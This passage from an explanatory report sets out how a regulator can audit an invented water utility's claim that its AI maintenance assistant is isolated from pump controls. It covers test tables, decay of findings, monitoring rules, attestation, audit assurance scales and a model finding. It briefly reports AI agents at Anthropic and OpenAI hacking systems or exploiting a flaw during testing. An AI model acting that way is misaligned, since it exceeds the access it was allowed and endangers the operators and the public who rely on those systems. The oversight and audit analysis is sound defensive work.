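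On the evidence so far, a regulator with limited time should do the simple connection tests first, since they would have caught most of the failures at Irregular. But OpenAI's case is more worrying for a critical service, because OpenAI had done its testing and was still wrong. In *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026), Kok Tin Gan, co-founder of the security firm NyxLab, says the work is increasingly about governing which authorities AI agents hold and which of their actions need approval. A reviewer can look up both in a plant's settings.

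### What the test finds at the utility

The auditor sits down at the assistant's server with one of the utility's administrators and uses the assistant's account.

| Attempt | What should happen | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Read the copied sensor readings | Succeed | Succeeded |
| Change a dummy reading in the copy | Fail | Failed |
| Make the database server contact a machine that the auditor set up | Fail | Failed |
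| Open a public web page | Nobody had decided | Succeeded |
| Create a draft work order | Succeed | Succeeded |
| Mark that draft as approved | Fail | Succeeded |

The first three results favor the utility. The assistant's account can only read the sensor database, and its change record shows this was true for the whole claim period. With its ordinary permissions, the assistant therefore couldn't use the database server to reach the pumps along the three-hop path. A flaw in the database software could still open that path, as happened with OpenAI's package service, so the reviewer records the route as "not refuted". The network statement as a whole stays "unsupported" because of the modems and the laptop.

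The assistant's server can open web pages. The model can't open them by itself because the assistant has no browsing tool, but a vendor update could add one without any change to the firewall. The utility decides to block web access from that server, except to the vendor's update address.

The search for passwords finds a login for the pump manufacturer's support website, which a technician typed into the notes of a work order in 2024. The assistant can read old work orders, and the manufacturer's staff use the website to reach the 14 modems. The manufacturer tries the login while the auditor watches, and it fails. The manufacturer's records show that it cancelled the login in April 2026, less than two months before the claim period began. The statement on accounts still holds, but only because of that cancellation.

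The last row of the table shows that a tool's account can have more permissions than the tool. The assistant's tool can only create drafts, so the utility had assumed that the assistant couldn't approve its own work. But the account the tool uses can edit any field, including the approval. The database's log shows that all 1,020 approvals came from planners' logins, so the assistant never used the account to approve its own work. Without the log, the approvals would not have been evidence that planners had approved the work.

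The auditor then checks where a draft work order goes. The utility's plant engineers also check the work-order database each morning to decide which pumps to run and which to hold in reserve. Using the assistant's account, the auditor writes a draft for a spare pump in the storeroom, titled "Test, no action needed". It appears on the engineers' screens within a minute, before any planner has seen it. One engineer explains that when a draft warns of a worn bearing, they often switch to the reserve pump without waiting for a planner to review it.

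The assistant can affect which pumps run through the work-order database, even though the firewall blocks every attempt it makes to connect to a controller. The network audit had correctly recorded the traffic to this database as normal office traffic. How far the engineers' judgement limits the assistant's influence is a separate question.

The utility removes the account's permission to edit approvals and hides drafts from the engineers' screens until a planner has approved them. The auditor then repeats all six attempts from the assistant's server. The database now rejects the approval, and a new test draft doesn't appear on the engineers' screens until a planner approves it.

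## Keeping the result valid after the inspection

When the auditor repeated the six attempts at the invented utility, the results were true of the assistant on that day. If the vendor adds a browsing tool the following week, the reviewer's file will still contain a passed test, but for a system the utility no longer runs. Several ordinary events can make a true finding out of date:

- **New supplier links.** A pump fails, its replacement comes with a built-in modem, and nobody at the main site hears about it.
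- **Software updates.** An update adds an AI feature or an outside connection to a product that the reviewer has already examined.
- **Emergency workarounds.** During a flood, an engineer connects a laptop to both networks so that colleagues can watch tank levels from home, then forgets to unplug it.
- **Staff changes.** The administrator who knew why a firewall rule had to stay off retires, and a successor turns it on to fix a fault.

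### How quickly a finding goes stale

Suppose undocumented paths appear at the utility at random, once in two years on average. In t years t/2 of them appear on average, so by the formula the auditor used for the 14-day traffic recording, the chance that none has appeared is

P = e^(−t/2)

| Time since the inspection | Chance that no new path has appeared |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 88% |
| 6 months | 78% |
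| 1 year | 61% |
| 2 years | 37% |
| 3 years | 22% |

Assuming one new path every two years may be too optimistic. During the six-month claim period, an engineering laptop joined the office Wi-Fi and nobody recorded it. One event in six months is a very poor basis for a rate, but if the true rate were two a year, the chance of a year without a new path would be only 14%. The table also assumes that the inspectors missed nothing. If they were 80% sure of the isolation on the day, the chance that it still holds after one year is 80% of the table's 61%, or about 49%.

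People also remove paths, which is somewhat reassuring for a regulator who cares mainly about whether the utility is isolated today. If 0.5 new paths appear per year and each lasts six months on average before somebody finds it, the utility has 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 open paths on average in the long run, and the chance of having none at a given moment is e^(−0.25), or 78%. If somebody finds each path within a month on average, that chance rises to 96%. Finding new paths quickly therefore helps even if the utility can't stop them from appearing.

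### Change notices

The remedy that takes the least work is to require the utility to tell the reviewer about changes. The utility and the regulator agree on which changes to report: a new supplier connection, a new version of the assistant, a change to its tools or account, a new firewall rule, an emergency workaround, and the departure of anyone who manages either network. The utility reports planned changes beforehand and emergency changes within two days.

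The amount of work depends on which checks each notice triggers. The utility changed its firewall rules nine times in six months, so a full review after each change would mean about 18 reviews a year. Instead, when a firewall rule is added, the auditor can rerun the path search, which takes little time once the settings are on file. When the assistant is updated, the auditor repeats the connection attempts from the assistant's server. Only a new supplier link requires someone to inspect the equipment in person.

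Notices cover only changes that somebody recognises as changes. Nobody at the utility would have sent one about the 13 modems that the pump manufacturer itself paid for, so the purchase contracts should require suppliers to send notices as well.

### Monitoring inside the control network

Permanent sensors can catch changes that nobody reported, and they will soon be compulsory on the US power grid. FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025) approved a NERC standard for monitoring traffic inside the security perimeter. The older standards concentrate on keeping intruders out, which FERC saw as a gap because a vendor or employee with authorised access can still introduce a risk.

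NERC's *CIP-015-1* requires operators to collect data on connections, devices and communications, protect that data from tampering, and detect and evaluate unusual activity. Monitoring software commonly builds a baseline of normal traffic and raises an alert when traffic departs from it. If a new modem started exchanging messages with a pump controller, a sensor at the pump station could flag it as an unknown device within minutes.

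A modem that was already in use when the software built its baseline would look normal, though. Monitoring therefore works best if it starts just after inspectors have checked what is on the network.

The rules apply in stages. *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* (2026), by Dragos, a company that sells monitoring, gives the timetable for the original standard and its successor, which FERC approved on 10 August 2026.

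| From 1 October | What operators must monitor |
|---|---|
| 2028 | High-impact control systems, and medium-impact ones with an outside network connection, at control centres |
| 2029 | Also the systems that control or monitor access to those control centres' networks and buildings |
| 2030 | Also the remaining medium-impact control systems with an outside network connection |
| 2031 | Also the access and monitoring systems that belong to those |

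An operator who believes a medium-impact system has no outside network connection doesn't have to install the sensors that could show otherwise, because such systems are exempt.

NERC's *Technical Rationale Project 2025-02 Internal Network Security Monitoring Standard Revision* (2025) explains that the standard also does not require operators to monitor serial cables, and that monitoring tools struggle with encrypted traffic and raise many false alarms until staff tune them. The standard excludes traffic to or from devices that NERC's security standards don't cover, which would often include an AI assistant on a business network. A separate standard covers malicious traffic at the perimeter's official entry points, which would not include a forgotten modem.

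NERC considers suppressing alerts during maintenance a sign of a mature programme, but that is when suppliers tend to connect. Operators also need only keep data on activity they judged unusual, and only until they have dealt with it. The reviewer should ask for a year's record of which machines communicated with which, because this takes far less storage than the traffic itself.

FERC estimates that the paperwork will cost about 400 operators a total of $11.6 million a year for the first three years, or roughly $29,000 each per year. Sensors and analysts cost extra. Industry groups opposed the extension to access systems, citing tight budgets, scarce staff and many false alarms. FERC replied that the groups had given no evidence that the extension would be costly and inefficient, and that operators could set alert thresholds. Dragos found adequate monitoring in only 46% of the OT environments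 it assessed, although its customers may not be typical.

### Whether a monitor adds a path

Operators sometimes object, with good reason, that a monitoring system is one more device connected to the protected network. FERC's order supports the objection. An intruder who takes over a monitoring system can learn how the operator controls access to its network and then use the system as a gateway into it.

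The answer depends on how the sensor connects. NERC compares several methods, including these:

| Method | Cost | Effect on the network |
|---|---|---|
| Passive tap in the cable | Extra hardware, and usually an outage to install it | Can copy every packet, though some vendors don't know what happens if it fails |
| Copy from a spare switch port | Little hardware and no outage | Loads the switch's processor and loses a few packets |
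| Summaries of who communicated with whom | No extra hardware to send them | Leaves out the content, and probably needs a two-way connection |

Summaries suit scattered sites, so they would be the cheapest choice for the utility's 120 locations, but they would probably add a two-way link.

In NERC's sample design for a safer arrangement, the equipment that collects data has no two-way network connection to the control systems. An optional one-way gateway separates that equipment from the computers that analyse the data. An intruder who took over the analysis computers could not send a command back through the gateway. The drawback is that a technician has to travel to each site to update the sensors.

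With that design, the benefit of monitoring almost certainly outweighs the added risk. The same would not be true if a supplier ran the monitoring service from its own cloud with remote access to the sensors, because that is the kind of link the inspection was meant to find. In either case, the reviewer should put the monitor on the network diagram and include it in the path search.

### Seals and cameras

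The IAEA has the same problem between visits to nuclear sites. It relies on seals and cameras to maintain "continuity of knowledge", its term for evidence that nothing has changed since an inspector last looked. In 2023 it verified 26,000 seals and maintained 1,376 cameras.

A seal doesn't need to be strong if it is hard to copy. The IAEA explains that each of its older metal seals has a number and unique markings on its inner surfaces, which the agency records before an inspector uses the seal. Someone who cuts the seal and fits a copy would have to reproduce markings they can't see without opening it. Inspectors had to send these seals back to headquarters for checking, but the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that inspectors can check a newer type on site. The agency has also installed laser curtains at five facilities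 to detect anyone entering a storage area, so it doesn't have to seal every container inside. A door alarm could do a similar job at a pumping station.

At the utility, a seal over the power connector of each of the 14 modems would show whether anyone had switched one on since the last visit. The modems would have to stay unplugged while sealed, so the manufacturer would need to agree to connect only on request. Sealing every control cabinet is less practical because technicians open them for routine work. If they opened each of the 120 cabinets once a month, the utility would use 1,440 seals a year, and inspectors could infer very little from a broken one.

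A seal shows that somebody opened a cabinet but not what they did inside. Seals also can't reveal a new modem in an unsealed cabinet or a software update. Cameras show who came, but someone has to watch the footage, and a camera that sends pictures out needs its own connection. The IAEA has cut viewing time with image-recognition software, which it has authorised at seven facilities in Canada.

Both tools depend on continued access. According to IAEA (2026), the agency's inspectors had gone nearly a year in 2026 without being able to verify Iran's previously declared enriched uranium, and the agency had warned in January that it could not rule out diversion without declarations and access. A water regulator can apply the same principle by treating its earlier finding as lapsed if the utility refuses a visit.

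### Repeat tests and incident reports

The connection attempts from the assistant's server take less than an hour, so the utility can repeat them every month. The auditor should add a few new attempts each time, because repeating the same ones will not reveal a route that nobody thought to try.

Incident reports take little effort to collect, but a clean record is weak evidence that a system is still isolated. FERC notes that NERC's 2024 annual report on cyber incidents included only three involving the high-voltage grid, two of which were attempts to compromise access or monitoring systems outside the perimeter. The number may be low because little happened that year or because the reporting threshold is too high. NERC has been working on a change to the threshold, and *Standards Subject to Future Enforcement* (Coyne, 2025) lists it as open for comment until October 2025.

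The regulator should ask for reports of any unplanned link between the two networks, whether or not it caused harm. Nobody at the utility would have reported the laptop on the office Wi-Fi as an incident, because nothing went wrong.

### Hardware attestation

A reviewer who tested one version of the assistant wants to know whether the utility is still running it. Hardware attestation can answer this without a visit. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use chips that can run software in an enclave, a shielded part of the machine whose memory the chip encrypts. The check goes like this:

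1. As the enclave starts, the chip computes hashes of its firmware and of the software it loads. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the code.
2. The chip signs the hashes with a secret key that nobody can extract from it.
3. The reviewer checks the signature against the chip maker's public key, which shows that a genuine chip produced it.
4. The reviewer compares the hashes with those of the version they tested. If they match, the enclave loaded the same software.

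The reviewer should also send a new random number each time for the chip to include in the statement it signs. Otherwise the operator could resend last month's statement.

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype for a harder problem, in which a developer won't show an auditor its model and the auditor won't show the developer the test questions. Each party checks the enclave's attestation, then sends its material encrypted. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. Later, a user can check that an answer came from the model that received that score. An optional first step compresses a large model and attests that the small version came from it.

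The team ran the prototype on Amazon's cloud with a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests.

| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | Graphics chip, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

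The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same processor cores without one, and about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. It takes about 15 hours to process 100,000 tokens, compared with eight minutes on the graphics chip. Most of the gap comes from running a language model on ordinary processors. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics chips with built-in enclaves to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. An enclave could not yet span several of these chips, which limits the size of the model. Everyone also has to trust the chip maker, and researchers have found several ways to attack such enclaves.

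At the invented utility, attestation would detect a vendor update that added a browsing tool, as long as the tool is part of the software that the chip measures. It would not detect that the assistant's account could approve its own work orders, because that permission is stored on the database server. Attestation also doesn't show that the approved software is free of flaws. The package service that OpenAI's agents exploited could have passed every attestation check, since the flaws were in the software that OpenAI meant to run.

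Attestation can't show that no other cable or machine exists. The signed statement covers only what one chip loaded, so it would be the same with or without a modem at location 57. Software in the enclave could be written to list the network cards it can detect, but only those on its own machine. Even if every computer on the utility's inventory passed, an unlisted computer could be missed, because it would send no statement and nobody would expect one.

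### Fixed dates or event triggers

For each path, the reviewer can ask whether a change would leave a record that reaches them without anyone having to remember to send it. If it would, the record can trigger the next check. If not, the reviewer needs a fixed interval, which follows from the decay formula. For a lowest acceptable chance c that no new path has appeared, the longest gap in years is

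T = 2 × ln(1/c)

The reviewer has to return within about five months to keep the figure above 80%, and within two and a half months to keep it above 90%. Few regulators could inspect every station that often, but they can repeat the inexpensive checks at the shorter interval and visit a random sample of stations each time.

| Path at the utility | Event that triggers a check | Longest gap without one |
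|---|---|---|
| Firewall rules | Any change in the firewall's own log | 1 year |
| The assistant's model, tools and account | An update, or hashes that no longer match | 1 month |
| Modems and cables at the stations | A supplier's notice, a broken seal or an alert from a sensor | 5 months |
| Engineering laptops | None that is reliable | 1 month |
| Staff who act on the assistant's drafts | A new group of staff gets access to the drafts | 6 months |

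Relying on triggers alone is risky because a year without notices could mean either that nothing changed or that changes went unreported. The fixed checks help distinguish the two. If a check finds a change that should have produced a notice, the reviewer shortens the interval between checks on that path.

Justifying a longer interval between checks takes much more evidence. To be 95% confident that new paths appear less than once every two years on average, the reviewer would need six years of checks that found none, since e^(−6/2) is about 0.05. A regulator who relaxes the schedule after one good year saves money but has little evidence to support the change.

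## Reporting the result and what remains unproved

An insurer or another regulator will probably read only the conclusion of the reviewer's report on the invented utility. If the conclusion is just "the AI system is isolated", they won't learn that inspectors found 14 undocumented modems and never visited 86 stations. To judge a finding's strength, readers need to know which statements the reviewer tested, who tested them, how much the tests covered and for what period.

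### Fixed meanings for each result

| Result | Meaning | Example at the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | A check found something that the statement ruled out | Technicians finished six jobs before a planner approved them |
| Unsupported | The reviewer knows of a possible route and can't show that it was closed | The 14 modems |
| Not refuted | Checks that could have disproved the statement found nothing | The assistant's account could not change the copied sensor readings |
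| Not examined | Nobody carried out a check that could have disproved it | Contractors' laptops |

"Confirmed" is missing because the reviewer can confirm only narrow facts, for example that the database rejected a change from the assistant's account on the day of the test. To confirm that no route existed anywhere for six months, someone would have had to watch every station and device the whole time.

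"Not refuted" is the easiest of these results to misread, so the reviewer should always print the coverage beside it.

| Loose wording | Wording that shows the strength |
|---|---|
| "There are no other modems" | "Inspectors found no modem at 20 of the 106 stations without a known one. They did not visit the other 86" |
| "The firewall blocks the assistant" | "No rule in force between 1 June and 30 November 2026 let the assistant's server connect directly to the control system" |
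| "The modems are secure" | "The manufacturer states that the modems accept connections only from its support network. It declined to release the settings" |

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit report on an AI company state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions with any reservations, reasoning, and recommendations. The scope section should say what the auditor left out and why, for instance because the company denied access. Under their proposal, the company can correct factual errors in a draft, and the auditor records the company's objections. The company's board, and in some cases regulators, receive the full report, while the public receives a summary that the auditor has attested is fair. That split would suit a water utility, which could publish the number of modems but not their locations.

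Brundage and colleagues also warn of "abstraction errors", in which an audit is right about the part it examined but misleads readers about the whole. For example, an audit could correctly find that the utility's firewall works, but readers could wrongly conclude that the pumps are out of reach, even though the modems bypass the firewall.

### Assurance levels

To show how much confidence an audit deserves, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They give the costs as loose estimates.

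| Level | Typical length and cost | What the auditor does | What can still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Tests one AI system from outside and largely trusts the company's statements | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, about $1 million or more | Relies mainly on direct evidence, samples logs and interviews staff | Problems in areas outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud |
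| AAL-3, high | Several years, perhaps several million dollars a year | Can examine any system or decision, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, perhaps several million dollars a year | Uses several independent teams, unannounced inspections and hardware checks | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They recommended it as the minimum for the most capable AI systems in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

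The AAL scale is meant for companies that build advanced AI models, so it fits a water utility only roughly. A review of the utility's original three documents falls below AAL-1, because even at that level the auditor tests the AI system. The reviewer could honestly write only, "The utility supplied three documents that describe the system as isolated. Nobody tested this."

The full inspection comes closest to AAL-2. Over about two months, the reviewer's team collected settings directly, questioned staff and tested the assistant as installed. Auditors at this level still assume that the areas they sampled are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them. The inspectors named each day's stations only that morning, which resembles the short-notice visits in AAL-4, but one demanding method doesn't raise the level of the whole audit while the modem settings are still secret.

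### Scoring independence

An assurance level mostly reflects how deeply the auditor looked. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) instead grades an audit's independence on three scales from 0 to 3. One scale covers the principal, which is whoever controls the auditor. Another covers the substrate, which is the technology an AI system depends on, such as its model, tools and hosting. An auditor that uses the same model as the system under audit tends to miss the same things that system misses.

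| Score | Principal | Substrate shared with the AI system under audit | Who could alter the evidence without detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model, tools and hosting | The AI system itself |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | A different version of the model, with some shared tools or hosting | The operator or the AI provider |
| 2 | An outside body that the audited party hires and pays | At most a shared cloud service | The provider, by faking a record before it enters a log that outsiders can check |
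| 3 | A body that a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, and an independent route to the data | Only someone who breaks the protected chip that produced the record |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores. The argument for this rule is that someone who wants an undeserved good result needs to corrupt only one of the three. Applied to the utility, the scales give roughly these scores:

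| | Paper review | Full inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | 3: the regulator appoints and pays the reviewer | 3: the same |
| Substrate | At most 3: a person reads the documents, but they all come from the utility | 3: people and an ordinary path-search program work from settings that the auditor collected |
| Evidence | 0: the utility's and vendor's own accounts | 1: logs that the utility's administrators could have edited |
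| Grade | 0 | 1 |

An average would give the paper review up to 2 out of 3, which is far too generous for three unchecked documents.

The full inspection earns only grade 1 because some of its conclusions depend on ordinary logs. For example, the evidence that all 1,020 approvals came from planners' logins is a database log on the utility's own server. Ghanem and Al-Bander modelled an audit with the same scores of 3, 3 and 1. The modelled audit caught most faults that leave an ordinary record, but none in which an operator rewrites the log afterwards. They chose the model's inputs instead of measuring them, so its percentages don't predict how a real audit would perform. The weakness remains, but the utility could largely fix it by signing each day's log and sending its hash to the regulator, so that later edits would be detectable.

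The scores could easily have been lower. If the regulator had made the utility pay for an outside auditor, as NIS2 allows, the principal score would probably have been 2. If the reviewer had used an AI model to read the settings and the vendor had refused to disclose which model the assistant runs on, the substrate score could have been no higher than 1, under the rule that "unknown is not independent". On the same scale, Anthropic's use of Claude to review 9.2 million flagged transcripts of Claude's own work would score 0 or 1 for substrate.

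Audits with the same lowest score can differ a lot. In the model, audits with grade 1 had anywhere from no chance to a 52% chance of catching the kind of fault they were worst at finding. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want all three scores published, so the utility's finding should give "3, 3, 1" as well as the grade. They also want the opinion signed by a named person who has the authority to withhold it, even when AI systems gathered the evidence.

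Genuine evidence can also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that records fingerprints of web pages at 3,413 addresses. At 74 of them, the program reading the pages stopped at a size limit, so the records were authentic but may cover only part of the page. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend that each important record show whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from and what it left out. The utility's Wi-Fi logs, for instance, go back only 30 days, so they can't support any conclusion about June.

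### What a clean result is worth

Suppose every check at another hypothetical site finds no undocumented path from the AI system to the control network. Before the checks, the reviewer put the chance of such a path at 50%. If there is one, a paper review would find it 20% of the time, and an inspection would find it 95% of the time.

If 500 of 1,000 such sites have a path, the paper review catches 100 of them and passes the other 400, along with the 500 sites that have no path. Of the 900 sites that pass, 400 (about 44%) have a path. The inspection then catches 380 of those 400, so 520 sites pass both checks, and 20 of them (about 4%) have a path.

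In general, if p is the starting chance of a path and m is the chance that every check would miss it, the chance that remains is

p × m / (p × m + 1 − p)

Here m is 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.04. All the inputs are invented, and the answer depends heavily on some of them.

| What changes | Chance of a path after two clean checks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% |
| The starting chance is 95% | 43% |
| The inspection would catch only 70% of paths | 19% |
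| One path in ten is of a kind that neither check could find | 12% |
| One site in ten without a path fails by mistake | 4% |

The starting chance is the hardest number to justify. A reviewer who takes literally Sean McGurk's 2011 testimony that no control network was separate might start at 95%, and would still put the chance of a path at nearly 50% after both checks. The inspection's 95% is also ambitious, because a random sample has to include many stations to find a few modems.

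The calculation multiplies the two miss rates, which assumes that a path the paper review missed is no harder than any other for the inspectors to find. That hardly matters in this example, because the inspection alone would leave a chance of about 5%. It matters much more when two similar checks follow each other. For two checks that each miss a path with probability m, Ghanem and Al-Bander give

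chance that both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

where ρ is the correlation between the misses, from 0 to 1. Suppose two inspections each catch 80% of paths. If their misses are unrelated, the 50% starting chance falls to about 4%. With a correlation of 0.5 it falls to 11%, and if the second team misses exactly what the first missed, to 17%. Sending the same team back with the same diagram is therefore worth much less than sending different people to work from different records.

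Publishing the catch rates and how the reviewer estimated them would be better than publishing a single final percentage, because readers could then use their own starting chance. The percentage also applies only to the day of the checks. The calculation doesn't apply to the invented utility, because its inspectors found undocumented connections.

### What no inspection settles

To find out whether planners check the advice in the drafts they approve, the regulator could have the utility plant 20 drafts with an obvious mistake, such as the wrong pump number, in the planners' queue. A supervisor would stop any approved ones before they reached a technician. If the planners rejected all 20, the regulator could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 14% of such mistakes, because planners who missed 14% would catch all 20 only about 5% of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05).

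Planners may read more carefully if they suspect a test, and obvious mistakes are the easiest to catch. If the assistant recommended a plausible maintenance schedule that slowly wore out the pumps, people might not recognise the mistake for years.

**Code that an AI system wrote.** An AI system's code can affect a plant long after anyone last used the system. Eric Byres, a controls engineer, wrote in a Communications of the ACM column that control systems constantly need files from outside, including new controller logic from engineering consultants. If a consultant wrote that logic with an AI coding tool, an engineer could carry it across a perfect air gap on a USB drive and install it. The utility's statement on files covers only what its own assistant produced, and a finished file usually contains no reliable sign of who or what wrote it. The utility can require suppliers to disclose AI-written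 code and can test every new version on a spare controller, though tests cover only the situations that somebody thought of.

NCSC advises operators to ask whether they know every component in a product, but a full list of components wouldn't show what happens at the supplier's end. The pump manufacturer's support staff could be using an AI tool to diagnose faults through the 14 modems. The utility's statements would then be true of its own assistant, even though another company's AI system was in contact with the pumps.

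The utility, the vendor or the manufacturer may keep information secret, much as developers can redact the reports of assessors they let inside. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, meaning they assume the missing evidence would have been unfavourable. They also want a fair process for settling disputes about such refusals.

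The pump manufacturer might have a good reason for refusing, for example if disclosing the settings would expose its other customers. An adverse inference against the utility would be a little unfair, since the utility didn't make that decision. But a good reason for secrecy isn't evidence that the modems are safe, so the statement remains unsupported. The utility can still unplug the modems or choose another supplier.

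### Whether air gaps are a myth

Security specialists have long argued that hardly any plant is truly isolated. Byres argues that if staff cut the network connection, patches and new logic will arrive on USB drives and laptops, which are harder to manage and just as easy to infect. He notes that Siemens recommended an air gap in a 2011 security notice and removed the advice a few months later. He considers the belief in isolation dangerous because companies that hold it neglect other defences.

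The evidence on how often plants are isolated is weaker than Byres's confidence suggests. He relies partly on McGurk's testimony, which was based on companies that had volunteered for an assessment. Christopher (2025), in *State of ICS/OT Security 2025*, surveyed 330 industry professionals for the SANS Institute. Of these, 22% reported a security incident in their control systems in the past year, and half of the incidents involved unauthorised access from outside. Only 17% reported no cloud use in their control or office networks, but the survey combined the two, so this doesn't show how many control networks are connected. SANS also reports that operators hastily expanded remote access in 2020 and that many of those arrangements are still in place.

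Many engineers nevertheless trust a physical barrier more than a software one. Waterfall Security's *Making OT Security Stronger Than IT* argues that information can enter most control networks through fewer than a dozen kinds of path, so an operator can secure each one. It also recommends protections that contain no software for an attacker to change, such as a valve that opens mechanically when the pressure gets too high. Ginter's *Offshore Norge 104* praises the June 2026 revision of a Norwegian offshore industry guideline for recognising physical separation and one-way gateways. Ginter is a vice-president at Waterfall, which sells one-way gateways, so the company has a commercial interest in the conclusions of both sources.

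NCSC, which doesn't sell the hardware, agrees that it is harder to undo by accident. But it suggests hardware controls mainly for high-threat or high-risk sites and accepts one-way network settings as the simplest form of one-way control. Mechanical protections also have limits. Waterfall Security's *Engineering Grade Protection for Data Center OT Systems* points out that they protect people and equipment by shutting things down. A shutdown would keep a pump from bursting but could leave 300,000 people without water.

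The two sides mostly make different claims, and both can be right. Few plants are truly separated, and a physical barrier is still harder to undo by accident than a firewall rule. Byres himself accepts that home thermostats and probably nuclear reactors have real air gaps. McGurk told the same U.S. House hearing that owners of equipment too old for new security software should "enclave" it in a secure environment or otherwise reduce the risk. The two sides do disagree about whether cutting the cable pushes more traffic onto USB drives. That varies from site to site, and an inspector can check it by comparing the removable-media log with the updates that staff have installed.

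A reviewer should be sceptical of any claimed air gap at first. But once inspectors have traced the cables and searched for radios, the air gap deserves more credit than a list of firewall rules, because someone would have to bring in equipment to defeat it.

### What the regulator can decide

The regulator has to decide something even when the evidence falls short.

| Decision | When it makes sense | What it would mean at the utility |
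|---|---|---|
| Accept with conditions | The remaining doubts are narrow and the operator can remove them | The assistant keeps running while the modems stay unplugged and sealed |
| Demand inspection | A check that nobody has done could settle the question | Inspectors visit the 15 stations that have other suppliers' remote-support contracts and that they haven't yet seen |
| Treat as connected | Settling the question would cost too much, or depends on someone who won't cooperate | The regulator disregards the isolation claim and requires the protections that an AI system with access would need |
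| Refuse | The possible harm is serious and the operator won't give access or fix the problem | The regulator rejects the claim and, if the law allows, orders the utility to switch off the assistant |

The decision should depend on the possible harm as well as the chance of a path. A 4% chance may be tolerable if the worst outcome is a pump that runs inefficiently, but not if the path leads to the equipment that doses drinking water with chlorine. NCSC advises operators to define risk thresholds before they design a connection. A regulator can likewise set its threshold before the results arrive, which makes it harder to adjust the threshold to suit the results.

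Waiting for more evidence means letting the assistant keep running. The safest default is to treat an AI system as connected from the day the isolation claim arrives and relax the requirements as evidence comes in. The requirements could include network monitoring, limits inside each pump controller that reject unsafe commands, and regular practice in running the pumps by hand. These protections may cost less than visiting the remaining 86 stations, and would also help against human intruders and ordinary mistakes. The drawback is that operators have less reason to build real isolation if they get no credit for it.

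For the invented utility, the regulator combines the first three options.

### A model finding for the utility

> The utility claims that its AI maintenance assistant was isolated from the control system from 1 June to 30 November 2026. It makes no claim about a malicious insider. The regulator appointed and paid the reviewer's team, which compared documents, visited the main site and 34 of 120 other locations, collected settings from 126 of 140 network devices, recorded traffic at the main site for 14 days and tested the assistant's account. The level of assurance is moderate. The independence scores are principal 3, substrate 3 and evidence 1, so the grade is 1. The claim is refuted for people, because technicians finished 6 of 1,020 jobs before a planner approved them, and plant engineers switched pumps because of drafts that no planner had approved. The claim is unsupported for the network.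 No firewall rule let the assistant's server connect directly to the control system, but possible indirect routes existed through 14 undocumented modems, a laptop that joined the office Wi-Fi and the database server. The team did not show that the assistant could use any of them. The claim is also unsupported for vendor support connections. It is not refuted for copied readings, accounts and shared services, vendor updates, or files on the utility's nine engineering laptops. The team did not examine contractors' laptops, the other 86 locations, the modems' settings, how carefully planners read drafts, or any AI systems that suppliers use. The utility may keep using the assistant, but the regulator will treat it as connected to the control system. The regulator will reconsider once the utility has unplugged and sealed the modems, replaced the database server's link to the historian with a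 one-way transfer, and kept engineering laptops off the office Wi-Fi for three months. Inspectors will also visit 15 more stations. This finding lapses after five months, or immediately if the utility changes the assistant, the firewall or a supplier connection without telling the regulator. The utility accepts the finding on people but objects that the modems have nothing to do with the assistant. The reviewer answers that the statement covers every route, whatever its purpose. The reviewer, who had the authority to withhold this finding, has signed it.
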